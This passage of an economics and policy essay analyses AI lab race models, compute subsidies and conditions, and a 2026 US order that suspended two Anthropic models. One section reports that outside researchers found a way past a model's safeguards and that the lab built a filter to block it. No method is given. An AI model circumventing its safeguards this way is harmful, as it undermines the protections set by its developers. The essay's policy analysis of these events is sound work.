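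A small subsidy can do the opposite. Suppose a careful lab has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has a 90% chance. The chance that neither causes one is 85.5%. The careful lab now gets slightly cheaper chips and uses some of them to become safer, raising its chance to 96%. But it also pulls ahead, so the rival moves chips from safety to performance, and its chance falls to 88%. The chance of avoiding a disaster altogether is now 84.5%. (These percentages are invented, but the paper describes the same mechanism.)

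It can even be better to subsidise the less careful lab. The resulting lead reduces the pressure on that lab to cut corners, while the careful lab is reluctant to do so even after falling behind.

More encouragingly, the paper finds that if labs disagree enough about how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it's better to help the lab that thinks safety is hard. But this doesn't hold when every lab can cause a disaster. That case seems closer to reality, since a lab in second place can still release a dangerous model.

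One lab may also get more performance out of each chip than its rival. When every lab can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the stronger lab is worse than helping the weaker one, because the weaker lab then neglects safety to keep up. When θ is high enough, helping the stronger lab is better, because a bigger lead puts it under less pressure. At the highest values of θ in the paper's example, though, subsidising nobody was best. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger lab is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder.

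Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameter values, so the patterns have not been proven mathematically. The policy that matters most here is a discount on compute in return for a promised level of safety, which the paper leaves for later work.

### What the 2026 race models add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a time dimension to the problem. In the model, three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its compute into safety, close to what Anthropic's July 2026 figures imply, and decides how much of the rest to use to make its models more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, so going more slowly usually helps.

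In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs use half their compute for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' combined value, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. If safety research had no lasting benefit, slowing down would increase the danger, because the world would spend longer with risky systems.

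The model shows why lowering the cost of safety might not slow a race. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is now the monthly discount rate. π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. With three labs, the threshold is 0.75% from discounting plus 7.5% from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, it falls to 0.25%, because no lab gains a head start and each decision counts the full hazard.

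Gan also tests a rule that a government could attach to compute, requiring every lab to use 25% of it for safety. In the model, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The chance doesn't fall further because the labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. Real labs probably wouldn't go that far, because OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of their revenue if they stopped serving customers. In the model, serving customers earns a lab nothing.

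A condition that binds only one lab is much less effective than the same rule applied to every lab. This seriously weakens voluntary deals such as federal leases, because the labs that want to move fastest can refuse them. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers more of the industry, but it provides for safety audits and doesn't limit speed. Gan's model therefore predicts that the accord won't slow the race, though the audits could make each AI model safer.

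In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), whom Gan cites, similarly find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. Giving a new competitor cheap public compute could therefore increase the risk. But neither Gan's equations nor those of Jensen and colleagues include the danger of leaving one company with so much power.

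Gan also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two companies' systems become more dangerous past an uncertain or rising safety limit. In the model, racing can continue indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to hold back. If that is right, a lease that gives government testers access could help labs trust each other, even if it doesn't change what safety costs.

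A government could also require labs that use public compute to publish their capability research. In Gan's model, if every lab published all its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors could read whatever was published. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't include harm that criminals might do with the published research.

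### The order that switched off two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control order requiring it to keep both models from foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

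The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The trigger was the method Amazon's researchers had found for getting past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this method more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about safeguard failures, and compute for government testing. The Commerce Department let some partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable came back the next day.

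A subsidy is unlikely to have produced a new safeguard and a set of promises in 18 days. Suppose the example lab's newest model brings in 40% of its $20 billion revenue, and the lab keeps half of each extra dollar. Losing the model for 18 days would cost the lab about $197 million. If $30 million of extra testing would cut the chance of such an order from 30% to 10%, the testing would save the lab about $39 million on average, so it would have reason to do the testing without a subsidy. A 25% refundable credit would cover only $7.5 million of the testing cost.

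The gate also works on a lab that pays no tax, and on one with $250 billion in reserves. If an 18-day stoppage came during a funding round, OpenAI, which still needs investors, might suffer more than Anthropic did. Google and Meta would lose a smaller share of their income, but they would still fall behind their rivals.

The threat may also have influenced other labs. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI did so without being ordered to, two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

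### How much safety the order bought

The order probably prevented little harm directly. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the release, so most of that work wasn't due to the order.

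A government restriction gives labs a useful incentive only if they know what will trigger it and what will lift it. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The administration reportedly finished a framework for new models in August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A lab facing an unpublished standard may focus on staying on good terms with officials, or on fixing the most embarrassing flaw.

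The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests the department may not have already had it. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

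The economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of prices and fixed limits helps explain when a gate is still worth these problems. If the government doesn't know what compliance will cost, a fixed limit works better when harm rises steeply past some point, as with a model that can help make a biological weapon, and a price works better when harm rises gradually, as with a model that finds a few minor software flaws.

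### Checking what the chips do

A cloud supplier can count a lab's chips and measure their electricity use, but it normally can't tell a safety experiment from capability research. If a law required 25% of compute to go to safety, a lab could relabel other work as safety work to meet the requirement, as it could to claim a tax credit.

Conditions about conduct are easier to check. An inspector can test whether outsiders could steal the model weights, and an evaluator inside the lab can see whether staff completed the promised tests. But the checks have to apply wherever the company trains or uses the model. The 2025 federal leases covered only models at the site or used in work done there, so a company could have avoided the conditions by training its most dangerous model on private land.

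A lab can also avoid a condition by changing supplier. Anthropic already rents from several suppliers, so a strict rule at one of them would probably only lead it to move some of its work to the others. Moving would take longer during a chip shortage, and a lab that is paying extra for capacity at short notice won't give it up to avoid a small cost. A rule that covered every large supplier would be much harder to avoid.

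A lab could move abroad, but that wouldn't necessarily free it from American rules. Most of the best AI chips come from American companies, so the Commerce Department can attach conditions to their export. Customers can switch models more easily than labs can move. A foreign company that loses access to an American model can use a Chinese one the same day.

### Labs that have already signed for their chips

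Long contracts weaken conditions on new support, because the conditions don't apply to compute a lab has already agreed to rent. If the example lab uses $10 billion of compute a year and has signed contracts for 90% of it, a 35% discount on the rest would be worth $350 million a year. That is nearly as much as the lab's safety budget, but without the contracts the same discount could have been worth up to $3.5 billion.

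The same contracts make a gate more powerful, because the lab has to pay for its chips whether or not it can sell the model that runs on them. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 come to about $194 million a day. During an 18-day stoppage, it would owe about $3.5 billion, though it could use many of the chips for research and older models.

Governments could still attach new conditions to some of the computing capacity Anthropic has under contract, because a few of its suppliers had yet to find finance or a building. A government could offer such a supplier a loan guarantee or a faster permit and require Anthropic to accept outside testing in return.

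OpenAI is probably the most exposed to conditions on public support, because it relies on partners to build much of its planned capacity. Anthropic could more easily refuse the support, at least while it has large reserves. Google and Meta could manage without a credit, but one worth 35% of their spending on data centres would be hard to turn down. SpaceX would have to consider how the conditions affect both xAI and the capacity it rents to Anthropic.
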